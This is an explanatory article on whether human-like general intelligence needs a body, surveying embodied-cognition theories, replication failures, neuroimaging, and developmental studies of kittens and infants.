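# Does human-like general intelligence require a body and slow experience of the physical world?

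## What is claimed when intelligence is said to need a body

Embodiment, in cognitive science and artificial intelligence, means having a body through which a system senses and acts. People, crows and warehouse robots have such bodies. A language model, a program that learns to continue text, has no body in the ordinary sense. Researchers disagree about whether this matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. One view combines three claims: a machine can become intelligent in a human way only by acting in the physical world; this will take years, because nobody can make the physical world run faster; and a mind that forms this way will end up resembling ours. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the next.

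The dispute is as old as the field. Turing (1950) proposed testing machines by conversation, and near the end of the essay he asked where engineers should begin if machines are eventually to compete with people in intellectual work. He said many people would start with a very abstract activity such as chess. The alternative was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English much as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

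The second route requires less of a body than it may seem to. A few pages earlier, Turing describes a child machine that starts with little built-in mechanism and learns the rest from a teacher. It would have no legs and possibly no eyes. In Turing's view, the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Keller did have hands and a sense of touch, however, which makes her a weaker example than he needed. He also assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. This is an early version of the idea that a mind's development can't be hurried, though he was estimating effort, not years. Language models later learned English by a route he did not list, from text and without sense organs.

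Positions in 2026 differ widely. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence, and suggests that language models may only simulate it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that today's language models show that it does. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take an intermediate position. They argue that intelligence requires grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they are about, but that a digital environment can supply it as well as a physical one.

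### Three claims that come apart

People who say that intelligence needs a body may be making any of three claims, and any one of these could be true even if the other two are false. The requirement claim is that human-like general intelligence cannot exist, or cannot develop, without a physical body. The pace claim is that the necessary experience takes years because nobody can speed up physical events. The convergence claim is that minds formed by acting in the physical world come to resemble human minds.

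The requirement claim could be true even if the wait were short and acting in the world did not by itself make a mind human-like. Suppose that every attempt without a body fails, and that ten thousand robots then learn in parallel and pool what they learn. A child who is awake for sixteen hours a day collects about 105,000 waking hours in eighteen years, and the fleet collects as many in under eleven hours. Suppose also that most such fleets produce minds with concepts nobody recognises, and that only careful design yields one that thinks like a person. This example depends on distinguishing elapsed calendar time from total experience, which is the hours of all the bodies added together. Whether pooled hours can replace one long life is an empirical question.

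The pace claim alone is true in a world where a bodiless system learns from experiments that people run for it. Some of what it must learn takes years to happen, so it has to wait for trees to grow and for patients to relapse or stay well. It comes to think like a person because people teach it. Robots that learn in the same world without such teachers end up thinking nothing like people.

The convergence claim would be true even if a language model reached human-like general intelligence after a few months of training on text, provided that robots which learned just as quickly by handling things came to sort the world into objects, causes and other agents much as people do. The claim concerns only minds that form through physical action, and does not address whether other routes produce the same way of sorting the world. A robot's slow progress therefore bears on the pace claim and hardly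 at all on the other two.

### General intelligence and the human kind

A common starting point for defining general intelligence is a sentence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also collected and examined more than 70 other definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Their own definition emphasizes variety, so a program that is unbeatable at one game but useless elsewhere does badly. It does not mention a body, and the environment can be a kitchen, a stock exchange or a file system.

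The definition also leaves out limits. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter call adding limited resources to it either superfluous or wrong. The AI researcher Pei Wang, whom *On the universal definition of intelligence* also discusses, instead defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The difference matters here because a body imposes limits, such as having only one pair of eyes, getting tired and needing to eat.

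General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, by any means. To be human-like, it must also resemble human intelligence in its concepts, ways of learning, limits or motives. A machine might share our concepts without having learned them as we do, or learn as children do without sharing any of their motives.

Ma and Narayanan count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, predicts signals, understands causality and learns from experience. They treat feeling, consciousness and the making of new goals as human properties that intelligence doesn't require, so an uncaring algorithm that only follows orders could qualify. According to Erika Johnson's summary for UC San Diego, Chen and colleagues also separate what intelligence requires from what evolution happens to have given humans. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human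 Intelligences*, start from human achievements. They ask what lies behind symphonies and scientific theories, and list invention, complex inference, self-awareness and embodiment as well as language. These researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they are not all describing the same thing.

Human-like general intelligence is a kind of general intelligence, so a proof that general intelligence needs a body would also settle the human-like case. A proof about the human-like case would not settle the general one, because perhaps only an embodied machine can think as we do, while others are just as capable in their own way. The claim that human-like intelligence requires a body can also be made true by definition, if being human-like is taken to include having a body. For example, if a mind is human-like only when it has felt hunger in a stomach, then a disembodied mind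 is not human-like. The claim is worth testing only if human-likeness can be described without mentioning the body.

### Four senses of "requires"

The simplest argument that general intelligence requires a body is that every agreed case of it has one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* relies on this argument, and adds that complex behaviour runs in an evolutionary continuum from animals such as the octopus and the chimpanzee to humans. Ma and Narayanan reply that these cases don't establish a requirement. They argue that survival is a long and difficult goal in a rich environment, and that goals in a digital environment could be just as difficult. Their reply has some force, because until recently animals were the only place to look for intelligence, so the sample could hardly have contained an exception. But how strong the reply is depends on what kind of requirement is being claimed.

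The strongest version of the claim is that a body is part of what thinking is. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states this as a constraint, arguing that a living body's physical limits, metabolic demands and sensorimotor coupling (the loop in which moving changes what one senses, and sensing guides the next move) constitute intelligence and are not accidents of its history. According to the paper, several lines of research agree that human concepts rest on bodily experience, but none establishes that a disembodied system cannot reach general intelligence. The paper leaves open whether a machine with abundant computing power would lack something structural or simply be a different kind of intelligence.

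Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, examines a strict version of this sense for one activity, inventing scientific hypotheses. His "Embodiment Necessity Thesis" is that the reasoner itself must be in continuous contact with the world, through senses and movement, to invent them. The thesis is Farmer's own reconstruction, and he allows that its supposed defenders may have meant something weaker. Its merit is that one good counterexample would refute it, and he offers a candidate. A model given a figure from work on gravitational memory proposed, and then verified, that the mathematical structure at its centre is equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass. Farmer treats this single episode as a reason to build a benchmark and does not claim that it shows a general ability. He also leaves out hypotheses about causes and interventions, where one would expect a body to help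 most.

A weaker, developmental claim is that a mind needs a body while it forms but can perhaps do without one afterwards. Farmer lists four jobs that the embodied traditions give to the body. It lets the physical world correct mistaken actions, gives symbols content through sensing and moving, allows an agent to learn causes by manipulating things as well as watching them, and helps people with similar bodies keep their words attached to the same objects. Someone could hold that a child needs all four and a grown mathematician none. Farmer does not dispute a developmental claim, but he groups it with a claim about provenance, that competence derives from representations which embodied communities built. Language models already meet the provenance condition, because they train on what embodied people wrote, but they do not meet the developmental one, which requires the learner itself to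 have had a body.

An engineer can reject both of these and still build robots, because a body may be the practical route. Ma and Narayanan, who deny any requirement in principle, concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a complex and consistent simulated environment is so hard to build. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) add that a robot with several senses collects sights and sounds already matched, because they occur together, whereas people otherwise have to gather and match such data at considerable cost. (They also hold the stronger view that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can truly understand.) A body is a practical requirement only while the alternatives are more difficult or expensive. If Chen and colleagues are right about today's language models, general intelligence arrived first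 without a body, and Ma and Narayanan's concession was unnecessary.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, make the remaining claim, that an AI system needs a body to convince observers that it has general intelligence. They point out that no accepted test for AGI exists, so recognition will depend on a rough consensus among experts. Superhuman chess and high marks in law exams did not produce that consensus. Written tests of common sense would persuade some people, but Tan and Jaiswal expect most discerning researchers to hold out until an AI system has controlled a robot successfully in live, uncontrolled settings for a long time. On this argument, ordinary life is a harder test than a written exam. Billions of people who could never pass a bar exam find food and shelter every day and cope with whatever goes wrong.

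This claim is about evidence rather than minds, since a machine in a sealed room could be generally intelligent without convincing anyone. As a prediction about researchers, it has been only partly right. Chen and colleagues did not require a robot. In the cascade of evidence they assess, the first level is adequate conversation, and the second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems. They judge that the leading language models have passed both, leaving only revolutionary discoveries of a kind that few humans make either. But four authors are not a majority, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* shows that some researchers remain unconvinced.

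Tan and Jaiswal also argue that AGI does in fact need a body, but their arguments are uneven. They say that general-purpose robots must have embodied skills, which is true but, as they admit, perhaps the least interesting point. Their argument about planning is better. A planner cannot find a feasible path through a building unless it accounts for headroom and how much weight the floor will bear. They also argue that language leaves out most of reality. The sentence that people can eat pork belly, for example, omits cooking, cleanliness, allergies and religion. These examples show that AGI needs knowledge of the physical world, but the dispute is over whether that knowledge has to come through its own body. A planner might learn about floor loads from an architect's drawings. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment also allows for a "physical or virtual environment", so a simulated body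 would meet the requirement they argue for, though it would not satisfy the sceptics they describe.

### Grades of embodiment

Much depends, then, on what counts as a body. In *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, Riegler (2002) complained that nobody seemed able to define embodiment in a way that excluded trivial cases. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, Ziemke (2003) sorted the existing definitions into six notions, four of which form a rough scale.

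The loosest sense of embodiment is structural coupling. Under a definition that Ziemke takes from Quick and colleagues, a system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some states of each can disturb the state of the other. Software meets this definition, and so does a granite outcrop in Antarctica, since the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of air.

Physical embodiment adds the requirement of a material body. This excludes software agents, but the granite still qualifies, as do tables and chairs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and others also require sensors and motors that connect the system to the world. Ziemke declines to make that a separate notion, because he sees no clean way to distinguish a sensor from any other channel through which the world affects a thing. The difficulty is real, but the narrower notion is still the useful one for the question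 of AGI. From here on, "embodiment" means having a body with such sensors and motors, and the body is physical unless the text specifies a simulated one.

Higher up the scale, the body must resemble an organism's in its form or in how it senses and moves. The likeness can be slight, as in a small wheeled robot whose two microphones were set as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the internal processing the robot needed to respond to particular sound frequencies. Humanoid robots have a much closer likeness. If our notion of grasping an idea rests on experience of grasping objects, a robot with no gripper could hardly be expected to understand that notion.

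On the strictest notion of embodiment, only living bodies qualify. An organism continually produces its own components and maintains its own organisation, whereas people build a machine from parts they have already made. Ziemke does not rule out future artefacts that maintain themselves as organisms do.

His other two notions are independent of the scale. Historical embodiment is a fit between system and environment that results from their past interaction. A program that organised itself could have it, but a table does not. Social embodiment is the role of posture, gesture and facial expression in dealing with others. The top of the scale is also broader than it looks, because bacteria have living bodies just as people do. Ziemke acknowledges that none of his grades explains which bodily differences matter for human thought.

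### Five cases

The table applies the scale to five systems, with the narrower version of physical embodiment in a column of its own.

| | Coupled to an environment | Physical body | Physical sensors and motors | Organism-like body | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | yes | yes | yes | depends on its build | no |
| Simulated robot | yes | no | no | only in simulation | no |
| Software agent on the web | yes | no | no | no | no |
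| Language model steering a robot arm | yes | yes, if the arm is part of the system | yes, if the arm and a camera are part of it | slightly | no |
| Adult who has become fully paralysed | yes | yes | senses yes, movement no | yes in form | yes |

The robot clearly counts as embodied, but researchers disagree about its simulated twin. Tan and Jaiswal would count it, since they allow virtual environments. Ma and Narayanan would not, because they define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats embodiment as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the state of the environment can change the agent's own sensors, decision rules and means of acting. An ordinary simulated agent that learns from reward already meets a formal minimum. An agent that must collect some resource to keep its eyesight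 sharp is more embodied, and a living organism, which the world can alter in almost any way, is the most embodied.

Ma and Narayanan's example of intelligence without a body is a web agent that runs on a server, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools and earns money by selling code fixes and small programs. The server is physical, but they argue that a computer's physical form does not influence its computations. But the agent relies on a cooperative human to move the money and get it past checks for bots, so it arguably still depends on a human body for some tasks. The agent may itself count as embodied under Paolo and colleagues' broad definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from it, including a router that adapts to network traffic. Paolo and colleagues foresee language models becoming personal assistants that would be embodied "within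 a symbolic realm", but they did not consider the language models of 2024 embodied because those learned mainly from fixed datasets.

Whether a model connected to a camera and a robot arm has a body depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The model alone is a program that sends commands to equipment, while the model, camera and arm together are a robot. Either way, the model may have gained nearly all its knowledge from text before anyone connected it to a motor, so it can have a body now without having developed in one.

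The paralysed adult is the reverse case, a person who has decades of bodily experience but can no longer move. If such a person still reasons well, thinking cannot require continuous movement. That would not count against the developmental sense of the claim. Nor would it count against the constitutive sense, provided that its defenders mean the body must be alive, not that it must move, because a paralysed body still digests food, regulates its temperature and feels pain.

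## What cognitive science means by embodied cognition

Embodied cognition is a family of theories that thinking depends on the body, not only on the brain's processing of symbols. It developed in opposition to the view that thinking is computation, which had dominated cognitive science since the mid-twentieth century. In that view, the senses turn light or sound into internal symbols, the brain transforms those symbols step by step according to rules, and the result is a sentence, a judgement or a decision to move. All the thinking happens in the nervous system, while the rest of the body delivers the input and carries out the output.

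Researchers who reject this picture do not agree on an alternative. In *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro (2007) concedes that it is hard to say much about the programme beyond the vague claim that it emphasizes the body's role in thinking. In a later book, he sorts its claims into three theses: conceptualization, replacement and constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* entry follows the same scheme and notes that one piece of research may lean toward several of the theses at once. The three theses have very different consequences for a machine.

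### Shapiro's three theses

According to the conceptualization thesis, the properties of an organism's body limit or shape the concepts it can acquire, so creatures with different bodies would understand the world differently. If so, a machine with no body would lack some human concepts, or have others in their place. That would be an obstacle to human-like intelligence, but not obviously to general intelligence. The thesis also challenges the convergence claim, since acting in the same world might not lead to the same concepts if the bodies differ.

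Defenders of the replacement thesis want scientists to explain thinking without the notions of symbol, representation and inference. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that the centrifugal governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, is a better model of the mind than the computer. When the engine runs faster, a spindle spins faster and two metal balls attached to it rise. The rising balls close the steam valve, the engine slows, the balls drop, and the valve opens again. A computer doing this job might measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction, whereas the governor does no calculation. Some researchers argue that the governor still contains representations.

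If minds work like governors, an AI system that computes over internal representations is the wrong kind of system, and more training data won't change that. A body alone wouldn't help either, because a robot could have arms and legs and still plan every movement by computing over an internal model. A milder version of the thesis keeps representations and gives up only the explicit rules. It comes from research on artificial neural networks, in which nodes excite or inhibit one another through weighted connections and nobody writes down rules for handling symbols. Language models are neural networks too, so the milder version doesn't count against them.

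The evidence for the radical version comes mostly from simple behaviour. One of its most-cited successes is a single equation that describes how people wag both index fingers. People who start by moving them in parallel, like windscreen wipers, switch to a mirror-image pattern as they speed up. The equation predicts this switch and the wobbling just before it. It is much less clear how such an account would explain thoughts about unicorns, or about what would happen if one sawed through a tree from the other side. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call such tasks "representation-hungry", because a person can't be in continuous contact with something that doesn't exist. Many of the tasks people expect a general intelligence to handle are of this kind.

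The constitution thesis is that the body is part of the system that thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is in the scone. Everyone agrees that the body affects thinking, as the oven affects the scone. Defenders of the thesis say that the body is more like the baking powder. This is the strongest sense in which intelligence might require a body. If the thesis held for every mind, a program without a body would lack part of the system that thinks, however well it performed.

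One argument for constitution relies on coupling. Two things are coupled when the equations that describe the behaviour of each contain a term for the other, as with populations of foxes and rabbits. Clark applies a looser version of this to writing. Writers often work out a thought by scribbling, reading what they have scribbled and thinking of something new, so Clark counts the paper as part of the thinking. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa call this a fallacy. They point out that a spinning bowling ball interacts with the surface of the alley, but the spinning does not extend into the alley. Defenders answer that they never meant just any causal contact. The words on the page play a part in the loop that produces the paragraph, while the scratching sound of the pencil does not. This reply excludes the least plausible cases, but it doesn't show that paper is part of thinking rather than a tool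 for it. Robert Rupert compares the paper to an axe, which does not become part of the person who chops down a tree with it.

Another argument, from Clark and David Chalmers, compares Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in his notebook, with Inga, who remembers the address. They argue that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is part of his memory. Shapiro sees a difficulty here for embodied cognition, because the argument works only if what matters is the job something does, whatever it is made of. In that case bodies as such don't matter, and software that did the same job as a body would presumably serve just as well. The argument therefore doesn't support the claim that a machine needs a physical body.

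### Barsalou: concepts as partial re-enactments

The conceptualization thesis has much more experimental work behind it. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou set out the leading account in 1999, which contrasts two kinds of symbol. The word "lake" has an arbitrary connection to lakes, since it doesn't look or sound like one and other languages use other words. Psychologists call such symbols amodal. On the computational view, all the symbols in our heads are amodal. Barsalou thinks they are modal, meaning that they retain information from the senses and movements through which we acquired them.

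Suppose a woman spends an afternoon at a lake. Seeing the water activates visual areas of her brain, hearing it activates auditory areas, and swimming activates areas that control movement. When she thinks about a lake months later, some of the same areas become active again, but the activity in her motor areas is suppressed, so she doesn't begin to swim. According to Barsalou, this partial re-enactment is the thought itself, rather than an illustration of a thought stored in some other form. Her concept of a lake is something like "a thing that looks like this, sounds like this and lets me swim in it". A creature with different senses and limbs would re-enact something else and so have a different concept.

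If people use their visual system to think about how things look, then giving that system another task should make such thinking harder. Pierce Edmiston and Gary Lupyan tested this in 2017 with questions about animals. Visual interference made people worse at questions such as whether a swan has a beak, but not at questions such as whether a swan lays eggs. This fits Barsalou's account of visual knowledge, and it also suggests that some of what people know about swans doesn't depend on vision in the same way.

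In an earlier experiment, Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis showed people pictures of objects such as pans and asked whether each object was upright or upside down. People answered by pressing a button on the left or right. They were faster when the handle pointed to the same side as the button, though the handle's direction was irrelevant to the question. The embodied explanation is that merely seeing a handle prepares the nearer hand to grasp it.

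But these experiments may not be about concepts at all. The philosopher Georges Rey distinguishes a concept from a conception. The concept of a bachelor is that of an unmarried man. Many people also think of bachelors as young, or as womanizers, which is part of their conception but not part of what the word means. How one grips a pan may likewise be part of one's conception of a pan. If so, a machine that had never held a pan could have the concept and would lack only some of the usual associations.

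### Lakoff and Johnson: abstract thought and bodily metaphor

Abstract concepts such as justice are difficult for any theory that builds thought out of perception and movement, because nobody can see or lift them. In 1980, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed a solution, starting from the observation that people understand unfamiliar things by comparing them to familiar ones. For example, a parent can explain an election to a child as a race in which the candidates are the runners. The child can then work out many things on their own, for example that a candidate who starts too fast may tire before the end, that some candidates will try to trip the others, and that there will be bad losers.

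This only works if the child already understands races. She may have learned about them through another comparison, but the chain has to stop somewhere, so people must acquire some basic concepts without metaphor. Lakoff and Johnson say these come from moving a human body. Their main example is "up". We stand upright, and nearly every movement we make changes our upright position, maintains it or takes it into account. They give similar accounts of front, back, pushing and pulling. We build more abstract concepts on these by metaphor, so those concepts also carry traces of the human body.

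Some concepts must have a source other than metaphor, because otherwise the chain of metaphors would never end. But that source might be innate, or it might be some kind of experience that doesn't require a body like ours. Lakoff and Johnson also claim that a spherical being could not develop some of our concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is speculation, because there are no such beings to test. Lakoff and Johnson are also wrong to think that reasoning by metaphor conflicts with computation, since a computer can carry the structure of one concept over to another. If they are right that the basic concepts come from bodily experience, a machine without a body would have trouble acquiring those concepts, but not extending them by metaphor.

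Other researchers have looked for more direct links between abstract words and the body. Moseley, Carota and colleagues (2011), in *A Role for the Motor System in Binding Abstract Emotional Meaning*, used words for emotions as a test case. They reasoned that a child can't learn such a word by having someone point at an object, but may learn it from how people act when they feel the emotion. If so, the brain's motor areas should respond to the word. This is plausible for "fear", but it is harder to see what action would play that role for "democracy". Dove (2011), in *On the need for embodied and dis-embodied cognition*, argues instead that people represent concepts in at least two ways, only one of which simulates bodily experience, which would make human thought only partly embodied.

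### The action-sentence compatibility effect

For years, the action-sentence compatibility effect was one of the best-known findings in the field. In *Grounding language in action*, Glenberg and Kaschak (2002) asked people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described a movement toward the body ("Art handed you the pen") and others a movement away from it ("You handed Art the pen"). Participants answered by moving their hand from a central button to one that was either closer to them or farther away. If people understand "Art handed you the pen" by simulating receiving a pen, they should be readier to move their hand toward themselves than away.

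Glenberg and Kaschak found this effect. In their first experiment, with 35 people, it was 155 milliseconds against an average response time of 1,766, or just under 9%. In another it was 170 milliseconds against 1,871. An effect of 9% is large for this kind of research, about the same size as the well-established tendency to recognize a word faster after a related one. Several laboratories reported similar results. Then Megan Papesh ran nine experiments and failed to reproduce the effect in eight of them, and other researchers knew of unpublished failures.

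Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, ran the largest test of the effect, in 18 laboratories. Glenberg, who discovered the effect with Kaschak, was also a co-author. The team published its methods and planned analysis in advance. It also committed to treating an effect below 50 milliseconds as too small to be interesting and one above 100 milliseconds as consistent with the earlier literature. Participants listened to 80 sentences, half of them nonsense, and a grey or black square showed which button to press if the sentence made sense. After exclusions, mostly for high error rates, 1,278 of the 1,492 recruits remained.

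No laboratory found a statistically significant effect. Among the 903 native English speakers, the standardized effect size (*d*, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small) was 0.0036. When a sentence described movement toward them, these people began moving their hand toward themselves an average of 1,928 milliseconds after the sentence started, and away from themselves after 1,929. Among the 375 non-native speakers, *d* was −0.019, which is also indistinguishable from zero. This figure is less reliable because the team had to discard many more sentences on which people made mistakes.

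A later consensus paper, *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, offers a partial defence. In almost every laboratory, the individual results form two humps, one on either side of zero, which suggests that some participants were faster when the directions matched and others were slower. These could be two real effects that cancel out in the average. The paper also calls the procedure complex, since participants had to decide on each trial whether to respond and in which direction. The possibility of opposite effects deserves a follow-up, but it doesn't support the original claim that matching makes people faster. Each participant heard only one version of each sentence, so differences between the sentences could also look like an effect in one direction or the other. Morey and colleagues suspect that this variation accounts for some of the inconsistency across studies.

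Even a reliable effect could have had another explanation. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that many of the sentences ended with words such as "to you" or "to Andy" just before the participant moved, so people may have been reacting to those words rather than simulating the whole event. Morey and colleagues conclude that their result undermines this test and others like it but leaves other kinds of evidence, especially brain imaging, unaffected.

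### Motor areas and the meaning of words

*Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex* (Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller, 2004) reports the standard imaging result. The strip of brain tissue that controls movement has separate areas for the face, arms and legs. Hauk and colleagues had 14 people silently read 150 action words in a scanner, 50 for each of these body parts, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The participants didn't know the purpose of the experiment and were told not to move. In separate scans, they moved their tongue, fingers or feet so that the researchers could locate the areas that control each one.

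Reading the words produced a similar map. The areas active for arm words overlapped with those for finger movements, and the areas active for leg words overlapped with those for foot movements. Face words activated an area near the one for tongue movements but not overlapping it, perhaps because many of them, such as "bite", are mainly about the jaw. Hauk and colleagues explain the pattern by learning. Nerve cells that are often active at the same time form stronger connections, and a child often hears "kick" while someone is kicking. The study tested only fourteen people, but each type of word activated its own location, which is a more specific result than a general rise in activity.

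This evidence still doesn't show that the motor activity is part of understanding, as the psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008. On their account, a person reads "kick" and understands it, and activity spreads to the motor system because the thought of kicking is associated with the thought of moving a leg. The word would mean the same without this activity. Brain scans can't distinguish this account from Barsalou's, because both predict motor activity. Caramazza and colleagues (2014) note that researchers disagree about whether the imaging and behavioural findings support embodied cognition at all, or are equally compatible with the classical view.

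One reply is that the motor response comes too early to be a result of having already understood the word. Hauk and colleagues cite earlier recordings of electrical activity in the brain that showed differences between types of action word after about 200 milliseconds. But activity can also spread quickly from one brain area to another, so speed alone can't show whether the motor response is part of understanding the word or follows it.

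A better test is to change the motor system from outside and look for a change in understanding. Transcranial magnetic stimulation does this with a coil that induces a brief current in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two studies from 2005 and reports that stimulating the motor areas for an action can affect comprehension of the words for it, which shouldn't happen if motor activity made no difference to understanding. This is the strongest evidence against Mahon and Caramazza. However, Pulvermüller (2005), in *Brain mechanisms linking language and action*, describes the language and action systems as connected in both directions, so a disturbance in the motor system could spread to the language system and affect the processing of a word whose meaning is stored outside the motor system. The reported finding is also only that stimulation can affect comprehension, not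 that it abolishes it.

Evidence from patients has the same weakness. Researchers have given versions of the action-sentence task to people with movement disorders. In one study, *Motor–Language Coupling in Huntington's Disease Families*, participants listened to sentences about actions with an open or closed hand and pressed a button with their own hand open or closed. The paper describes the task as sensitive to deficits in Parkinson's disease as well. That suggests a link between language and movement that disease can disturb, though a change in reaction times doesn't mean patients have stopped understanding the sentences. Damage to sensory and motor areas does sometimes impair knowledge of objects and actions, but the effects are usually slight. The strongest form of Barsalou's account, in which the re-enactment is the concept, would predict severe effects.

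### What follows for other thinkers

The adult evidence supports a modest version of the conceptualization thesis. When people think about concrete things and actions, they often draw on the systems they use to see, hear and move, and the stimulation studies suggest that this sometimes contributes to understanding. Researchers still dispute whether it forms part of the concept, and the case for abstract concepts is weak. The same experiments give little support to replacement, since a re-enactment of a lake is itself a kind of representation. They also give little support to constitution, since the motor cortex is part of the brain, and someone who thinks that the brain does all the thinking can accept all of these results.

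None of this shows that every thinker must use a body. The experiments compare people who all have bodies, and they mostly measure how much a particular condition helps or hinders them. If the action-sentence effect had turned out to be real and as large as it first appeared, people would have been about 9% slower when the movement didn't match the sentence, but they would still have understood the sentence. In a 2005 study, Taylor Martin and Daniel Schwartz found that children are better at working out a quarter of eight when they can move pieces of pie around than when they can only look at them, but a pocket calculator can do the same calculation without handling any objects.

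Supporters of embodied cognition also argue more generally that thinking evolved for the sake of acting. Glenberg and colleagues (2013) write in *From the Revolution to Embodiment* that "Cognition exists to guide action". This may well explain why human brains reuse their motor systems to process language, since an animal that already has good machinery for moving and perceiving has good reason to use it for other tasks. But a machine with a different history might process language using different mechanisms.

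Conclusions about the role of bodily re-enactment in human thinking apply to all thinking only if nothing else could play that role. Experiments on ordinary adults can't test this, because every participant has spent decades in a body. People whose bodily experience was different from the start, such as those born blind or without limbs, provide a closer test.

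## How movement and the senses shape a growing mind

If a mind needs a body while it forms, a young animal that misses some kind of bodily experience should grow up without the abilities that depend on that experience. Researchers have tested this by controlling how kittens and babies move, and by studying people who grew up without arms, sight or the strength to sit. Moving around helps some skills develop, but people who miss a great deal of movement or perception still develop far more than a strict version of the claim predicts.

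### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic experiment in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked around as it liked. The other rode in a small gondola on the opposite side, and a linkage moved the gondola whenever the walking kitten moved. Both kittens saw much the same scenery, but only the walker's view changed because of its own steps. The rider was roughly like an AI model trained on video from a child's head camera, which receives the images without making the movements.

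Held and Hein then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a table with a transparent top. A patterned surface lies just under one half of the top and far below the other half, which makes the second half look like a drop. The walkers avoided the drop, while the riders showed no sign of telling the two halves apart. But after about two days of moving freely in the light, the riders behaved normally.

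*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes several follow-up experiments. In one, kittens rode first and then took turns walking. They took many more hours to start stretching out a leg toward an approaching surface than kittens that had always walked. In another, each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It later passed the cliff test with the walking eye and failed it with the riding eye. This experiment controls for timidity and weak legs, which would have affected the kitten whichever eye it was using.

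Boredom is harder to rule out. Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and one team suspected that the riding kittens had stopped paying attention. The team let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. None of these kittens walked during the sessions, but they learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side. Kittens that had similar amounts of light but nothing to hold their attention did not learn to do this.

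Bermejo and colleagues point out that the attentive kittens were still active in a broader sense, because they could move their heads or steer the cart, and took an interest in what was happening. That is fair, but it differs from Held and Hein's conclusion that the animal must produce its own movements. If watching toy cars is enough, walking makes the learning more likely but isn't necessary.

*Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the objection that the riders may have seen depth perfectly well but not yet learned to connect what they saw with how to move their legs. The cliff test can't settle this, because the only evidence of what a kitten sees is where it steps. All the kittens could also walk, and the riders lacked only the experience of seeing the world change as they walked.

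### Crawling and the fear of heights

Human babies go through a similar change at home. Mothers report that a baby who has just started to crawl will go straight over the edge of a bed, but avoids the edge two to four weeks later. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews the research on why this happens. Babies can see a drop before they can crawl, but it doesn't bother them yet, so better depth perception is not the reason. When an experimenter lowers a six-month-old who can't yet crawl toward the shallow side of a visual cliff, the baby puts out its hands to meet the surface. Over the deep side, it doesn't reach out and lands happily on its belly.

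Anderson and colleagues explain the change by the way a scene streams past a moving person. This streaming gives us a sense of our own motion, which is why a passenger in a stationary train can feel that their own train has set off when the one alongside moves. Adults carry young babies facing in all directions, so the streaming these babies see has no regular connection with where they are going. A crawling baby mostly looks straight ahead, so it learns that streaming at the edges of its vision means it is moving, and it starts to use this to keep its balance. At a drop, the nearest surfaces are suddenly far away, so the streaming almost stops and the baby feels unsteady.

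Crawlers might also be more mature than other babies of the same age. To deal with this, Audun Dahl and colleagues randomly assigned babies who couldn't crawl either to drive a small motorised cart by pulling a joystick or to go without. They then measured each baby's heart rate while lowering the baby toward the deep and shallow sides of the cliff. The drivers' heart rates differed more between the two sides. The drivers also swayed more when the walls of a specially built room moved past them, and the effect of driving on heart rate depended on this response to the walls.

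Because the babies were randomly assigned to drive or not, this is good evidence that driving caused the change. But driving differs from crawling, since the cart supported and carried the baby, who only had to pull a joystick. Some babies in the comparison group, who had never moved around by themselves, also responded strongly to the moving walls, and their heart rates showed the same signs of wariness. Anderson and colleagues accept that locomotion may not be necessary for these changes, but say it matters because it practically guarantees the experiences that cause them.

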